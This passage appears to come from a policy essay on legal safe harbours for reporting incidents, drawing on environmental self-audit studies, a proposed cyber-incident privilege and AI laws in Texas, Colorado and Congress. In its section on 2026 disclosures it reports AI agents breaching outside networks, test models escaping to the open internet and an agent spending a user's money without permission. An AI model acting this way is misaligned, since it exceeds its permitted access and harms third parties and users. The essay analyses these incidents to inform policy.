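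Toffel and Short report that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Their earlier research found that a facility was more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected it, prosecuted it or singled it out for closer attention. Immunity from prosecution also encouraged disclosure. The offer of leniency therefore seems to work best when firms think the regulator might catch them anyway.

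*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) questioned the policy's success. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* cites its finding that over 90 per cent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. These violations are more serious for inspectability than they sound, because some were failures to report toxic emissions. But the finding suggests that firms rarely used the policy to disclose the pollution itself.

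Firms that disclosed their violations seem to have improved. The 2007 version of Toffel and Short's study found that regulators inspected these firms less often afterwards and that their compliance records got better. In the 2008 version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, both effects appeared only at facilities with clean past records. The 2011 journal version, which has the same title, reports that firms that disclosed violations improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

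Better compliance records alone would be weak evidence. Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors may be more lenient towards firms that report their own violations. Leniency is less able to explain better environmental performance, but firms that were already cleaning up may have been the most willing to report.

*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared the effects of state privilege and immunity laws on toxic emissions from industries in all fifty states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege for audit documents reduced emissions by 15.7 or 8.1 per cent, depending on the statistical model. Complete immunity for violations that a firm reported itself increased them by 11.7 or 4.5 per cent. The journal version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013), also found that privilege tended to reduce pollution and that sweeping immunity increased it.

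A likely explanation is that both privilege and immunity make it safer to look for pollution, but privilege leaves the penalty for polluting in place, while immunity takes away much of the reason to prevent pollution. However, 20 of the 22 states with complete immunity also had privilege, which makes the separate effects harder to measure. In a state with both, the estimates imply that emissions fell by about 4 per cent overall. Another limitation is that the factories reported their own emissions.

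### Protecting the analysis but not the facts

A privilege that covers everything a firm writes about safety can hide more than intended. Schwarcz and colleagues, whose interviews showed how lawyers keep reports on cyberattacks from being written, propose a narrower privilege. It would cover a firm's response to an attack, including messages between its technical staff. In exchange, the firm would have to disclose specific evidence about the attack.

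Suppose hackers enter a company's network through a server that its staff had left unpatched for eight months. The company's investigators write a frank report that explains the mistake and recommends repairs. Customers who sue could not obtain the report, but they would get the server logs, copies of the disks and other forensic evidence. They could also obtain emails from before the attack in which an engineer warned about the server. Their own expert could then show the company had been careless.

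The proposal would let a company study its mistake without producing a report that claimants could use against it. Claimants could still prove the mistake from the raw evidence, so the company could not use the privilege to hide it. The privilege would apply from the time of the attack, so the company would not need to put a lawyer in charge of the investigation. It would still apply if the company shared the report, so an insurer could demand a copy and compare it with reports from hundreds of other attacks.

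Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest stopping claimants from using later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness. American courts already have a similar rule for physical safety, so a shop can fix a broken stair without admitting fault. A company that made only some of the recommended repairs would also need the privilege, because the proposed rule might not cover the repairs it skipped.

The proposal depends on who collects the evidence. If the company chooses what to preserve, anything it doesn't collect may be lost. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore suggest independent or automated collection, with software to turn raw logs into reports claimants can understand. Without such help, the privilege would favour companies over claimants who cannot afford an expert.

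Security work done before an attack would get no new protection. Schwarcz and colleagues found little sign that fear of lawsuits prevented such work, and they worried that companies would use a wider privilege to hide routine logs and scans.

An AI version could work similarly. If an agent broke into another company's network, its developer would have to hand over the agent's logs, the model version and the settings of its safety controls, but the engineers' discussion of what went wrong would stay private. However, AI systems make small errors all the time, and a developer could label every bug review as incident response. Lawmakers could prevent this by granting the privilege only after the developer had reported the incident to the state.

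This protection would do little for a developer that is afraid to test before release, since someone injured later could still obtain the earlier red-team report. Protecting those reports too might encourage testing, but it would also hide the best evidence that the developer had ignored a warning. There is too little evidence that AI developers are cutting back on tests to justify extending the protection yet.

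### State and federal defences for AI

Texas goes further in protecting companies that test. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovered a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming. The defence also covers violations found through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Act does not expressly require the company to have fixed or disclosed the violation, although the state must give companies 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

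The Texas defence probably matters less than it appears to. The Act mostly prohibits deliberate conduct, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but tests are more likely to find unintended flaws. A rejected applicant can also sue under other discrimination laws, where the defence does not apply and the test report may be the best evidence against the company.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set stricter conditions for its defence. A company had to discover and cure the violation, and otherwise comply with a recognised risk framework. Requiring a cure avoids rewarding a company that finds a violation and does nothing about it. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026 while lawmakers discussed replacing it, so the defence has no real track record.

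Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect developers from civil lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model's design and performance, and promptly document any serious new failures they discovered. This would improve access to existing information but give developers little reason to produce more, because those that looked for fewer failures would have fewer to document.

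### Reporting channels and a choice of rules

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends trialling safe harbours for candid, early reports. It would combine them with mandatory near-miss reporting, rules on which data developers must preserve, and independent investigations of serious cases. A trial makes sense because no one has shown that a safe harbour designed for aircraft pilots would work for AI companies.

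Under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not give the provider immunity. Bastians and Herbosch suggest a softer form of protection that would not need a new law. The AI Office could announce that it will treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring them rather than punishing them. This promise would be easy to introduce and to withdraw, and would not bind courts or authorities elsewhere.

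*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes liability safe harbours under regulation and a financial incentive for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. A developer that reported only trivial bugs could lose money, but only if someone could tell it was withholding information.

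The economist Roland Fryer proposed in The Wall Street Journal in March 2026 that regulators offer firms a choice of rules, designed so that the choice reveals how risky each firm is. In one version, a firm could either open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter regulation, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability for any harm.

Suppose the audit track would cost a safe firm $1 million and a risky one $10 million, because the auditor would find problems that the risky firm had to fix. Strict liability would cost the safe firm $2 million on average and the risky one $8 million. The safe firm would choose the audit, and the risky one would choose strict liability. A firm that did not know which kind it was, and thought both equally likely, would expect to pay $5.5 million under the audit or $5 million under strict liability. If it could find out before choosing, it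 would expect to pay only $4.5 million, so it would gain from any test that told it which kind it was and cost less than $500,000.

But nobody would then inspect the riskiest firms. Choosing strict liability would also be cheap for a firm that could cause far more damage than it could pay for. A regulator would need to inspect such firms whichever track they preferred.

### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

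Without a safe harbour, the timing of disclosure can vary widely. In recent incidents, OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within days of the victim's announcement, but about four months passed before outside researchers linked its agents to the trouble at RubyGems.

OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government health portal in June. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI has not said whether it reported this breach to the EU's AI Office.

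OpenAI was open about the Hugging Face attack, but the AI Office still sent it a formal request for information and California still sued it. This is a poor test of whether disclosure brings punishment, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and the attack did more known damage than the RubyGems incident. OpenAI might well have faced a lawsuit if it had said less. The Australian reaction also shows that staying silent can anger a government even when the damage is small.

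A safe harbour like the one in aviation could have covered the late-May warning that models under test were reaching the open internet, but not the later attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes accidents. An engineer who reported the problem within ten days would have alerted an outside body by early June, about a month before the attack. That body could have warned other developers to check their test environments. But staff may not have thought the problem worth reporting. To avoid this kind of omission, NASA encourages reports of even minor-seeming incidents.

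The protection that Schwarcz and colleagues propose would have kept OpenAI's later analysis of its mistakes private, but not the original warnings. California could still have used those warnings to argue that the attack was foreseeable. The softer European promise would bind only the AI Office, so it would not have prevented California's lawsuit either. A developer with customers in many countries may therefore remain cautious unless several governments offer similar protection.

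### Cloaks and uncompensated victims

Environmental groups objected that self-audit laws let polluters go unpunished, and the higher emissions in states with complete immunity partly support this objection. Under similar laws, an AI company could find a serious danger in a test, report it and then do nothing about it. It could also put embarrassing documents through an official audit to make them privileged.

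State laws that make firms' environmental audits privileged generally withdraw the privilege if the firm does not diligently correct the violation, and they do not let it cover information that the law requires in other reports. An AI law could likewise protect a developer's commentary on a test but not the scores, logs or repair dates. Like the EPA's policy, it could refuse protection for repeated violations and for reports made only after someone else had found the problem.

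Compensation is a harder problem. Under the RISE Act, a patient harmed by a doctor who relied on a faulty AI system could generally sue only the doctor. If the doctor had taken reasonable care, the patient might get nothing, even if the developer could have prevented the error. The developer would also have less reason to prevent such errors.

Lawmakers could avoid this by waiving only the part of an award that punishes the developer. Suppose the $300 million award in the testing illustration, against a firm that knew of the defect, consists of $100 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. If the law waived the punitive damages for a firm that tested, reported and tried to repair the defect, L1 would fall to $100 million, the same as L0. The firm would again have reason to test, though only barely, and the victims would still receive full compensation.

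*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, as well as no-fault compensation, which pays victims without deciding who was to blame. One example is an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. Few people would sue over such a sum, but many might claim a refund from a simple scheme, and the claims would leave a record of how often agents make this mistake. But if all developers paid the same amount into the scheme, a careless one could pass most of its costs on to the others. To prevent this, each developer's contributions would have to rise with the harm its systems caused.
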